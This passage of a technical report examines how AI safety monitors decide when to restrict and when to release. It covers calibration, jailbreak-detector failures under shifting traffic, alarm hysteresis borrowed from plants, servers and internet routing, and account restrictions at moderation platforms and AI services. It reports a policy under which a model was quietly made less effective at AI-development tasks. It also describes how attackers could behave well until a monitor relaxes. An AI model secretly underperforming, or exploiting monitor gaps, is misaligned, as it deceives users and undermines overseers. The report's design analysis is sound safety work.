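For a reversible gate, the number of false activations doesn't measure how long they last. The developer could instead limit the average share of safe time during which the gate is on. Conformal risk control can handle this measure as long as raising the thresholds never increases it. Hysteresis meets this condition if the developer keeps the deadband fixed when moving the thresholds. Adding a minimum on-time can violate it, because a higher threshold may start the timer later and keep the gate on after a lower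 one would have released it.

The developer also has to choose the unit for counting alarms. If each alarm makes a person review a whole task, the limit should apply to tasks, even if the monitor scores every token. De Negri and colleagues calibrated per reply with a limit of 5%, and 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy replies in their main test set raised an alarm.

Counting by task leaves less calibration data, because ten tasks with 100 replies each provide only ten independent units. To be 95% confident of staying within a 5% limit, Gao's method needs at least 59 safe units, or 29 for a 10% limit. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so the method did not set a threshold. With 100 safe units and a 5% limit, this confidence-based rule allows one false alarm during calibration, while the average-based rule allows four.

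### When the traffic changes

A carefully calibrated threshold can fail when the monitor is used on prompts from different users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. Chance error from calibrating on only 200 prompts could explain rates up to about 9%.

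Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its earlier detection had depended on a high false-alarm rate that the original test didn't reveal.

A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many jailbreaks a monitor catches. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of these prompts scored in a narrow range just below the threshold that gave the 5.4% rate, so a slight change in traffic could make a monitor like this appear to miss nearly all of them or catch every one.

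Harmless variety alone can have a similar effect. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with a reference set. When Leong replaced uniform test prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. Leong ran this experiment on only one classifier.

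Smoothing doesn't correct a shift like this and may make the problem worse, because a threshold calibrated for averages can be closer to normal scores.

Recalibration needs recent examples that are known to be safe. A developer might treat all ordinary traffic as safe, because nearly all of it is, but this fails when the limit is strict. If the limit is 0.1% and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the harmful requests alone could account for the whole 0.1%. The threshold would then rise until it let most of them through. People would need to check the highest-scoring examples before the developer uses them.

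Updates to the models can also make a threshold obsolete. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting each new detector's scores to a scale on which a given score always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate, so the threshold can stay the same after retraining. In one test, false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% came within 2.3% of their intended values, so a target of 1% would give at most 1.023%. This keeps false alarms steady on similar traffic but doesn't guarantee that the new detector catches as much.

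The monitored model can change too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Shifting the embeddings by 1% to 2% made the classifiers fail, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. The paper recommends retraining and rechecking such classifiers whenever the model changes.

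*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequential test that raises an alarm when a classifier's error rate has probably risen by more than a set amount. The test needs no labels for new data because it estimates errors from the classifier's own uncertainty. If a shift in the data makes the classifier confidently wrong, its uncertainty stays low and the test may not raise an alarm, so some regular checking against labelled examples is still necessary.

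The single threshold is easier to maintain, because recalibrating it means choosing one number using recent safe outputs. The sequential test has a fitted model for every step, and refitting these models requires examples of both successful and failed runs, including enough long runs for the later steps.

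## What have industrial, server and network alarms shown?

Chemical plants, data centers and internet providers used deadbands, delays and counting rules long before AI monitors existed, so there is a record of how these rules perform in practice. In plants, tuning individual alarms has removed most of their repeats. Server monitoring tools let engineers set separate rules for starting and clearing an alert. In internet routing, a penalty meant for unstable routes also cut off healthy ones, and a leading operators' group advised providers to stop using it.

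### Recommended settings for plants

Two documents guide much of plant alarm design. One is the standard ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation issued in 2009 and updated in 2016, according to ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024). The other is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

*Advanced Analysis and Redesign of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Kondaveeti, 2013) lists the starting values that earlier editions of the two documents suggest, with the deadband expressed as a percentage of the instrument's operating range.

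| Measurement | Deadband | On-delay or off-delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

With a deadband of 2% of the gauge's range, a pressure alarm that starts at 40 bar on a gauge reading from 0 to 50 bar would clear at 39 bar. Sources differ on some values. Musa, in *Why should I use an alarm deadband*, gives EEMUA's figure for level as 2% and also lists 1% for chemical composition.

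Even a correct table is only a starting point. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, points out that every signal has its own structure and noise, and recommends using the signal's history to set its deadband. But Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* reports that almost every plant has hundreds of sensors with an alarm deadband of zero.

Octave, which sells alarm-management software, recommends an on-delay of zero unless engineers have identified a specific problem, because an on-delay leaves the operator less time to respond. It allows off-delays more freely on low-priority alarms, but wants engineers to assess both kinds of delay individually on urgent alarms.

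According to Control Global, when a five-second delay fails to stop false alarms, engineers commonly make the mistake of lengthening it to five minutes, which also hides real alarms. A different technique, or a combination of two, may work better, and repairing the instrument or correcting the alarm limit is better still.

### Measuring chatter

Kondaveeti reports ISA-18.2's rule of thumb that an alarm is chattering if it repeats three or more times in a minute. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, count how often the same alarm sounds twice within a set interval, usually 60 seconds. Some plants have reported more than 100,000 chattering alarms in a day.

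The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) also defines fleeting alarms, which start and clear quickly but don't rapidly repeat. An off-delay doesn't prevent them.

Kondaveeti proposes an index that measures how badly an alarm chatters:

1. Record the number of seconds between each alarm and the next.
2. Divide 1 by each of these gaps.
3. Average the results.

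Gaps of 5, 10 and 20 seconds between alarms have reciprocals of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which average to an index of about 0.12. An alarm that repeats every 20 seconds, or three times a minute, has an index of 0.05, which Kondaveeti uses as the cutoff for the worst cases. Long gaps add almost nothing to the index. The calculation needs only a log of when alarms started, so a developer could apply it to an AI gate's interventions without storing any conversations.

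An alarm that starts once and never clears scores zero on the index, so an excessively wide deadband would look like a success. Plants also count stale alarms, which have been on for more than about 24 hours. Dunn and Sands mention one that had been on for 13 years, and a survey in which about 30% of stale alarms came from equipment that was off because nobody needed it. An AI service could likewise keep a list of restrictions that have outlasted their cause.

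Hysteresis can also apply to an operator's overall alarm rate. In the IChemE Safety Centre's example, an alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five. The gap between the two thresholds prevents a rate that hovers around ten from being counted as many separate floods.

Alarm floods can be dangerous. Kondaveeti recounts that before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators faced an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours. They failed to identify a sticking valve, and liquid built up until a vessel overflowed.

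### Alarm counts before and after tuning

Kondaveeti compared about a month of records from before and after engineers redesigned two plant alarms:

| Alarm | Change | Alarms before | Alarms after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Added a five-reading moving average | 218 | 26 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Density | Widened the deadband from 1% to 5% | 1,248 | 44 | 0.085 | 0.002 |

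The flow alarm already had the recommended 5% deadband, but this was not enough for such a noisy signal. Before the changes, many alarms came only a few seconds apart. Afterwards, the shortest gap between two alarms was close to 300 seconds for flow and 200 seconds for density.

There was no comparison group of unchanged alarms, so a calmer month could explain part of the drop. But the very short gaps disappeared, which suggests that the changes caused much of it. Kondaveeti notes that the engineers relied on experience and did not consider detection delay. The counts also don't show whether the redesigned alarms still caught every real problem in time.

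In another case, engineers reviewed a plant's alarms weekly for four months, and the weekly total fell by more than 90%. They used filters, deadbands and delays, but they also removed duplicates, such as a pair of alarms that read the same density probe by two routes. Dunn and Sands report that when a plant checks whether each alarm needs a response, it often removes half of them. A developer with several overlapping AI monitors might gain as much from a similar review as from smoothing the monitors' scores.

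Octave shows how to choose a delay from recorded alarms. The engineer measures how long each alarm lasted and how long it stayed off before activating again, then calculates how many alarms each possible delay would have removed. In one example, 93% of an alarm's activations lasted 15 seconds or less, while some lasted several minutes. A 30-second on-delay would have removed over 96% of the activations, and a one-minute off-delay about 72%.

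The on-delay performs better in this comparison because it removes brief alarms. Octave argues that an alarm that clears by itself within seconds probably didn't need an operator. That argument is weaker for an AI agent, whose risk score may return to normal because the agent has finished deleting files.

### Delays and counts in server alerts

Prometheus, an open-source program for monitoring servers, has an on-delay called "for" and an off-delay called "keep_firing_for". In an example from Prometheus' *Alerting rules*, an alert fires once a service's average response time over five minutes has exceeded half a second at every check for ten minutes. The alert then stays on until five minutes after the average was last above half a second. The rule combines smoothing, from the five-minute average, with both kinds of delay. Without either delay setting, the alert starts and stops at the first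 check that crosses the threshold.

The off-delay also keeps an alert from clearing as soon as measurements stop arriving. But like a wide deadband, it can hide a second failure. The online discussion *what to do about flapping alerts?* gives the example of an alert that counts failed disks. If a second disk fails after the first is back in service but before the off-delay ends, Prometheus treats both failures as one alert. A separate alert for each disk would solve this. Similarly, an AI service that tracks cyberattack and weapons requests separately would detect if a user restricted for one began asking about the other.

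Amazon's monitoring service CloudWatch uses *m*-of-*n* rules. With one-minute periods and a four-of-five rule, the alarm turns on when the metric was too high in any four of the last five minutes.

The same count decides when the alarm clears, so the alarm can clear too easily. AWS's *Alarm evaluation* gives the example of a three-of-three rule, where the alarm turns on after three high periods but turns off after only one normal period. Engineers who want the alarm to clear more slowly can use a newer type, described in AWS's *PromQL alarms*, that has a pending period for starting and a separate recovery period for clearing.

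An alarm that requires several high readings can go off too early when data is missing. According to AWS's *Why did my CloudWatch alarm send me a notification*, this can happen after a single high reading if the engineer has set CloudWatch to count missing data as high. AI monitors also time out or crash, so their developers must decide how to treat missing scores. Counting them as harmful blocks ordinary users during an outage, while counting them as safe removes the protection. CloudWatch has a third state for insufficient data, and an AI service could use a similar state to pause risky actions while letting others continue.

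The schedule of the checks also adds delay, which adjusting the threshold or the count can't remove. CloudWatch evaluates alarms that cover more than a day only once an hour, using data up to the start of that hour. In AWS's example, a job fails at 10:02, the check at 10:03 doesn't include the failure, and the alarm goes off at 11:03.

### Detecting the flapping itself

Network engineers call chattering "flapping". The monitoring program Nagios Core checks for it directly, by looking at how often a service changes state. Naemon's *Detection and Handling of State Flapping*, the documentation of a related program, sets out the method:

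1. Store the results of the last 21 checks, which allow for 20 changes of state.
2. Calculate the percentage of those possible changes that occurred.
3. If the percentage rises above a high threshold, mark the service as flapping.
4. Remove the mark only when the percentage falls below a low threshold.

Nagios calculates a weighted percentage of changes in a service's state, and its documentation gives an example where the result is 31%. With thresholds of 30% and 20%, Nagios would mark that service as flapping until the percentage fell below 20%. This applies hysteresis to the rate of switching instead of the original measurement.

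While a service is flapping, Nagios suppresses further notifications and adds a comment to the service's record, according to Packt's *Managing brief outages with flapping*. That spares the people on call, but the service may really be failing. Naemon's documentation lists thresholds that are too low, troublesome services and real network problems as possible causes of flapping. An AI safeguard could instead use the same detector to keep the intervention on when the gate starts to flap and send the case to a reviewer.

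### Pairing a short window with a long one

A single averaging window has to compromise between speed and sensitivity to slow failures. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) recommends several pairs of windows instead. Its example is a service that promises 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, which leaves an "error budget" of 0.1%. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by that 0.1%, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. An alert fires only if the burn rate is above the limit in both windows of a pair:

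| Long window | Short window | Burn-rate limit | Error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | Open a ticket |

The long window shows that the failure has used a significant part of the budget, and the short one shows that it is still happening. If a healthy service suddenly fails completely, its one-hour error rate passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds. Once the service recovers, the five-minute window ends the alert within five minutes, whereas the one-hour window alone would have kept it on for most of an hour. If the service instead starts failing 0.7% of requests, the first pair never fires, but the second does after about five hours.

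The workbook advises against using an on-delay for this kind of alert. An on-delay holds back the alert for a total outage as long as the alert for a minor fault, and one good reading restarts the timer. If a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, an alert that checks the current error rate and has a ten-minute on-delay will never fire, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly budget.

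An AI developer could watch the share of an agent's actions that a monitor flags in the same way. A short pair would catch a burst of flagged actions, and a long pair would catch a steady trickle. The method assumes that a small number of failures is acceptable, which is reasonable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a weapon.

### How route flap damping failed

The internet consists of many separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach and by what path. A faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, and each change spreads to routers around the world. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, set out a remedy that combines a decaying total with hysteresis:

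1. Add a penalty to a route's total each time the route changes.
2. Let the total decay exponentially.
3. If the total rises above the suppress threshold, stop using the route.
4. When the total falls below a lower reuse threshold, start using it again.

With Cisco's traditional default settings, a router adds 1,000 to a route's penalty when a neighbor withdraws the route and 500 when its path changes. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the penalty rises above 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls below 750. If a neighbor withdraws a route three times, one minute apart, the penalty reaches about 2,870 and the router suppresses the route. Without further changes, the penalty takes 29 minutes to fall to 750. The settings limit any suppression to an hour.

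One failure can cause many changes. When a route disappears, a distant router isn't told at once that every path is gone, so it tries a second path, then a third, as each neighbor in turn reports the loss. This is called path exploration. With Cisco's settings, three path changes followed by a withdrawal add up to a penalty of 2,500, which is enough to suppress a route that has failed only once.

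Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed this with a mathematical model and simulations in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*. They found that a route withdrawn once and then announced again could stay suppressed for up to an hour, even with the settings that European network operators recommended at the time. Networks with many connections were especially at risk because more alternative paths mean more changes after each failure. A company that had paid for extra links to improve its reliability could therefore be unreachable for longer.

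In 2006 the routing working group of RIPE, the European network operators' forum, advised against using flap damping at all, and by 2011 most operators had turned it off. That year, in *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues used measurements of real routing traffic to show that a much higher suppress threshold would spare routes going through normal path exploration and still suppress some of the most persistently unstable ones.

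RIPE accepted damping again in 2013 on that basis. The internet standards document *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (2014) recommends a suppress threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. At 6,000, a route that a neighbor withdraws once a minute stays in use until the seventh withdrawal, and the single failure that added 2,500 does not trigger suppression. The document also suggests a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes, much like Anthropic's shadow deployment of its classifiers.

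The same document told manufacturers not to change their existing defaults, to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most of them still with the outdated default settings.

### What carries over to AI monitors

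The routing failure is directly relevant to AI systems that count violations. The routers counted messages instead of failures, and the network produced many messages per failure. Similarly, if a monitor wrongly blocks an AI agent's command, the agent may try two variations of it. If those are blocked too, a rule that acts after three blocks will count the monitor's one mistake as three violations. One message can also be counted several times if several monitors flag it. Grouping related flags into one incident before adding a penalty would avoid both problems.

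Developers of AI monitors can also use recorded alarms to choose a delay. They should repeat this after each update to the monitor, because old defaults tend to stay in use.

The specific delay and dead-zone settings used for industrial alarms don't transfer to AI monitors. A 60-second delay can suit a temperature alarm because a large tank heats slowly, while a language model can go from harmless to harmful text in one sentence. A dead zone of 5% of a flow meter's range is a fixed amount of flow, but 5% of a classifier's scale can mean something different after retraining. Engineers can measure a sensor's noise while the plant runs steadily, but a monitor has no equally simple baseline because even harmless rewording can change its score.

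Plant alarms also have other protection behind them. Kondaveeti lists automatic shutdown systems, pressure-relief devices and containment walls among the layers that still work if an operator responds late or not at all. A plant can therefore tolerate some alarm delay that would be unacceptable in an AI service whose gate is its last safeguard. Some users of an AI system will also test its monitor for gaps that let them go unnoticed, a problem that plant equipment does not pose.

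## How do platforms and AI services impose and lift restrictions?

Users have long tested social networks' moderation for gaps. The networks restrict accounts as well as single posts, so they need rules for how long a restriction lasts and how a user can get it lifted. Some AI services now need such rules too, because they respond to a flagged request by restricting the rest of the conversation or the whole account.

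### Remove, review or leave alone

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, separates the monitor from the gate. One model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022). According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may remove a post automatically when its systems rate a violation as nearly certain, and less certain cases go to people. TikTok similarly says that it leaves up videos with no apparent violation and uses automatic removal mostly for clear-cut violations such as nudity.

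The uncertain cases form a review band like the one for Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, but they go to people instead of a second classifier. People are much slower, so the order of the queue matters. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. A doubtful post that is spreading quickly can therefore reach a reviewer before a clearer violation that few people have seen.

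The threshold for automatic removal also reflects policy. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Both changes reduce wrongful removals at the risk of leaving more violations up.

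### Strikes that expire

Removing a post is a single decision, but Meta also keeps a count of an account's violations, which it calls strikes. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the usual consequences on Facebook:

| Strikes | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning only |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | One day without posting or commenting |
| 8 | Three days |
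| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | Thirty days |

Restrictions and strikes expire separately. A user with seven strikes can post again after a day, but each strike stays on the account for a year, so the next violation will probably bring a longer restriction. A strike counts in full until it expires, unlike the penalty in route flap damping, which decayed a little every minute.

Because strikes expire after a year, the penalties fall mostly on people who break the rules often. Someone who gets a strike every ten weeks never has more than six at once, too few for the one-day ban, while someone who gets one every seven weeks reaches eight. Meta can still disable an account that keeps breaking the rules, and for the worst offenses, such as child sexual exploitation, it does so after one violation.

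Meta's *Counting strikes* also limits how quickly strikes can build up. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as one strike. This avoids the problem with internet routers that counted every message about a single failure. For most violations, Meta gives no strike for a post more than 90 days old.

If Meta finds that it removed a post by mistake, it restores the post and removes the strike and the restriction. Restoring only the post would leave the user closer to the next ban because of Meta's mistake. A user can also remove a first strike by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke, which millions have done, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*.

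### Wikipedia's limits on automated reverters

Wikipedia uses programs that undo edits they classify as vandalism. If the author makes the edit again, the program may undo it again, and the article switches back and forth like a chattering gate. Most Wikipedia editions forbid human editors from making more than three successive reverts, but a program has no such limit unless its developers add one.

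In 2024, the developers of Automoderator, a program that reverts wiki edits, added a setting for the number of times it may revert the same user on the same page within 24 hours (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement a limit and configuration for same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator*). Automoderator already left an edit alone if it only reversed one of the program's own reverts. But if the user changed the text slightly, Automoderator treated it as a new edit and could keep reverting it indefinitely.

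Older programs have stricter limits. ClueBot NG reverts a user at most once a day on any one page, and ChenzwBot only once per page. Salebot also stops after one revert, unless another contributor has since reverted the same user on that page.

In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of ClueBot NG's developers explains that the bot's daily limit on reverts lets a wrongly reverted user redo the edit, but also lets through "a fair amount" of repeated vandalism. One wrongly reverted user hadn't known that a second attempt would work and worried that it would look like more vandalism. The developer wanted to make this clearer but had not found a way to tell honest users without also telling vandals.

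This limit suits Wikipedia because other editors can still undo the vandalism later. It would be a poor rule for a classifier that blocks weapons instructions, since anyone could get them by asking twice.

### What the error figures show

The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that Meta's precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

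Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure for an earlier quarter, when Meta incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes so little of what people post. If it removes 1% of posts and 9% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts. The smaller figure measures the risk to a typical post, and the larger one measures how likely a removal is to be wrong.

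For strikes, the second figure matters more. If every removal produced a strike and 9% of removals were wrong, independently of one another, an account with seven strikes would have a 48% chance of at least one wrong strike. The true chance could be lower, because not all removals lead to strikes and precision may be above average for frequent violators. It could be higher for people who often discuss a subject the classifier handles badly, because the classifier would tend to repeat its errors.

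Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision by having people check a sample of its actions. Unlike appeal data, the sample can include actions that nobody appealed. But the estimate combines automatic removals with decisions by human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the automatic threshold is in the right place. It also leaves out violations that Meta missed.

Errors can also come in bursts. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A fault like this might last only days, but any strikes it caused would count for a year unless someone corrected them.

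The 2010 argument over ClueBot NG involved the same confusion between rates. Its developers set it to revert at most 0.25% of legitimate edits. One editor assumed that 10% of all edits were vandalism and that the program caught 60% of them. On those figures, 3.6% of its reverts would be mistakes, or about 90 a day. The editor thought this would drive away newcomers, who made most of the wrongly reverted edits. One of the developers replied that the program saved volunteers a lot of work.

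The developer then raised the threshold until the program made no mistakes on 963 legitimate test edits, and estimated the new false-positive rate at about 0.1%. The test was too small to confirm the improvement, because a true rate of up to about 0.3% is also consistent with no errors in 963 edits. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* later reported that the program caught about 40% of vandalism at the 0.1% setting and 55% at 0.25%. If 10% of edits are vandalism, the stricter setting lowers the share of reverts that are mistaken from 3.9% to 2.2%.

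### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could move a ChatGPT user to a different model in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the system chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

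A rule like this switches back as soon as a message no longer triggers it. The router may also read earlier messages, but it has no separate condition for switching back, so it can chatter when a conversation stays close to the threshold.

Users complained mostly about false triggers and secrecy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on one user's tests, in which harmless emotional or personal prompts and questions about ChatGPT's own persona often went to the stricter model. OpenAI had originally presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category. Many of the angriest users were paying subscribers, according to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. They had chosen a model and could not turn the router off.

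OpenAI then updated the default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to distress and related problems by 65% to 80%. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) said it would send sensitive parts of some conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan but kept it for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that users who lost the router also lost the special routing for distress. OpenAI said its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

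The rollback is weak evidence against switching models message by message, because the router also sent difficult questions to reasoning models, which are slower and cost more to run. A source told WIRED that the waits had reduced the number of daily users. The benchmark gains don't show that the new default model handles distress as well as the router's specialized models did, because OpenAI's published results compared it with the earlier default model.

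Judging messages one at a time can also miss risk that emerges gradually, through subtle or changing cues. By May 2026 OpenAI was working on this problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for recognizing such risk.

### Moving flagged requests to another model

Anthropic made the opposite choice with its latch on Fable conversations. Once a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, it stays there until the user switches back. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same rule for switches between Opus models. Flagged biology requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go from either model to Opus 4.8.

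Users of the Claude apps can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic blocks some requests, including attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, without offering a replacement model.

Users can reset a switch only if they know about it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its policy was to make the model less effective at some AI-development tasks without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

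OpenAI has applied restrictions to whole accounts. When its monitors detected suspicious cybersecurity activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the company sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. This didn't suit everyone, so the company planned to judge individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

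GPT-5.6, released a few months later, still had account-level restrictions, though milder ones. If an account makes many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run an additional safety check on every request from it, including unrelated ones. The user can wait for the check or retry with a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI says it won't switch models silently. The checks stop after a period without enough risky activity. New risky activity extends them, and reporting a mistake doesn't end them immediately.

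An extendable period can last much longer than its stated length. Suppose the period is seven days, and a biologist's legitimate work triggers false flags at random, each of which restarts the seven days. If there are *λ* flags per day on average and the period is *T* days, the average restriction lasts (*e*^(*λT*) − 1) / *λ* days. The table compares this with a fixed seven-day period, during which new flags have no effect.

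| False flags per week | Average restriction, extendable | Share of time restricted, extendable | Share of time restricted, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 days | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 45 days | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 206 days | 99% | 83% |

OpenAI gives no single duration and requires a high volume of risky requests, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate it for GPT-5.6. They also show why people whose ordinary work resembles misuse need another way out of restrictions. Both companies have programs that give verified professionals less restricted access.

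OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its most capable cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, while it reviews an account's activity. How long the restriction lasts depends on the speed of the review and the user's behavior.

### A watch state for agents

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a monitor with explicit hysteresis for groups of AI agents. The monitor combines 20 signals, such as response times and repeated tool calls, into a "Trust Margin" from 0 to 100. High scores are good, so a restriction starts when the score falls and ends when it rises.

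| State | Enter when the score is | Leave for the state above when it is | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 85 or below | 88 or above | Score the system more often |
| Alert | Below 70 | 73 or above | Run fewer low-priority tasks at once |
| Circuit-break | Below 50 | Any score, after a person confirms | Shut down in a controlled way |

With scores of 86, 84, 86, 87 and 88, the system would enter the watch state at the second reading and leave it at the fifth. With a single threshold at 85, it would leave at the third. The three-point gap prevents chattering only if noise moves the score by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

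Making the return rule stricter as the response gets more drastic makes sense, because staying in the watch state by mistake only leads to some extra monitoring. A wrongful shutdown does much more harm, but the system can't end one automatically because it would have to determine that the problem was over using the same score that failed to prevent it.

Liu ran the monitor for 15 days on six agent profiles and did seven sandbox experiments. The published results cover how well the system forecasts its score and how it responds to deliberate faults, but they don't compare the three-point gap with a single threshold or a wider gap. Scores recorded in use ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, so they never fell below the shutdown threshold of 50. A high score means that the system is running reliably, but the monitor doesn't read what the agents write, so an agent could score high while doing something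 harmful.

### Restrictions that only tighten

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes *RiskGate*, a control system for AI agents that handle transactions and use tools. RiskGate monitors changes in an agent's behavior and can stop the agent or lower four thresholds of its own, which makes the rules stricter. It can never raise those thresholds, so any loosening has to come from outside the automatic system.

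Their main reason is security. If a monitor relaxes after a period of good behavior, an attacker can behave well until it does. The system also always has a permitted action, because it can stop even when every threshold is at its strictest setting.

The drawback is that mistakes accumulate in one direction. In the running example, safe scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the alarm threshold starts at 3 and every alarm lowers it by 0.25, false alarms alone will bring it down to 2 after about 1,300 safe readings on average. It then takes fewer than 100 more readings to reach 1, because each reduction makes the next false alarm more likely. RiskGate sets a minimum for each threshold, which would stop the decline but leave the agent's threshold at that minimum.

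RiskGate's formula could add to this problem. It calculates the safety margin for a change in behavior as 1 minus the ratio of the measured change to the threshold. With a change of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the margin is 0.6. Tightening the threshold to 0.4 lowers the margin to 0.5, although the agent is behaving as before. Since RiskGate tightens its thresholds when the margin appears to be heading toward zero, one adjustment could prompt another unless the software accounts for this effect. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar loop for groups about whom a system has little data, where strict thresholds produce more blocks, which then seem to justify the thresholds.

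RiskGate applies the same one-way principle within a single decision. Each action goes through several checks, and no later check can approve what an earlier one has blocked. If five independent checks each wrongly block 1% of safe actions, together they block 4.9%. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the classifier can clear a request that the probe flagged.

Marín and Chaudhary support RiskGate with mathematical arguments and two worked attack scenarios. They have not tested its performance, and leave quantitative experiments to later work.

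### How long does each return rule hold?

These systems return to normal in four basic ways: immediately, at a separate clear threshold, after a set time, or when a person resets them. The table applies each to the running example, with a raise threshold of 2, one score per message and harmful scores averaging 2. In this example, the timed rules end a restriction after five or twenty consecutive messages below the raise threshold.

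| Return rule | Average length of a false restriction | Average time before a mistaken release during harm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, as in ChatGPT's router | 1.0 messages | 2 messages |
| Clear threshold of 0 | 2 messages | 44 messages |
| Timed, five messages | 5.4 messages | 62 messages |
| Timed, twenty messages | 26 messages | About 2 million messages |
| Reset by a person | Until the reset | No automatic release |

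In this example, using a separate clear threshold is the improvement with the smallest drawback. It makes mistaken releases 22 times rarer and lengthens the average false restriction by one message. Waiting for five messages makes mistaken releases rarer still, but false restrictions last almost three times as long. These figures assume independent errors. If a harmless conversation keeps scoring high for the same reason, such as a medical term in its first message, it will stay restricted for longer under every automatic rule.

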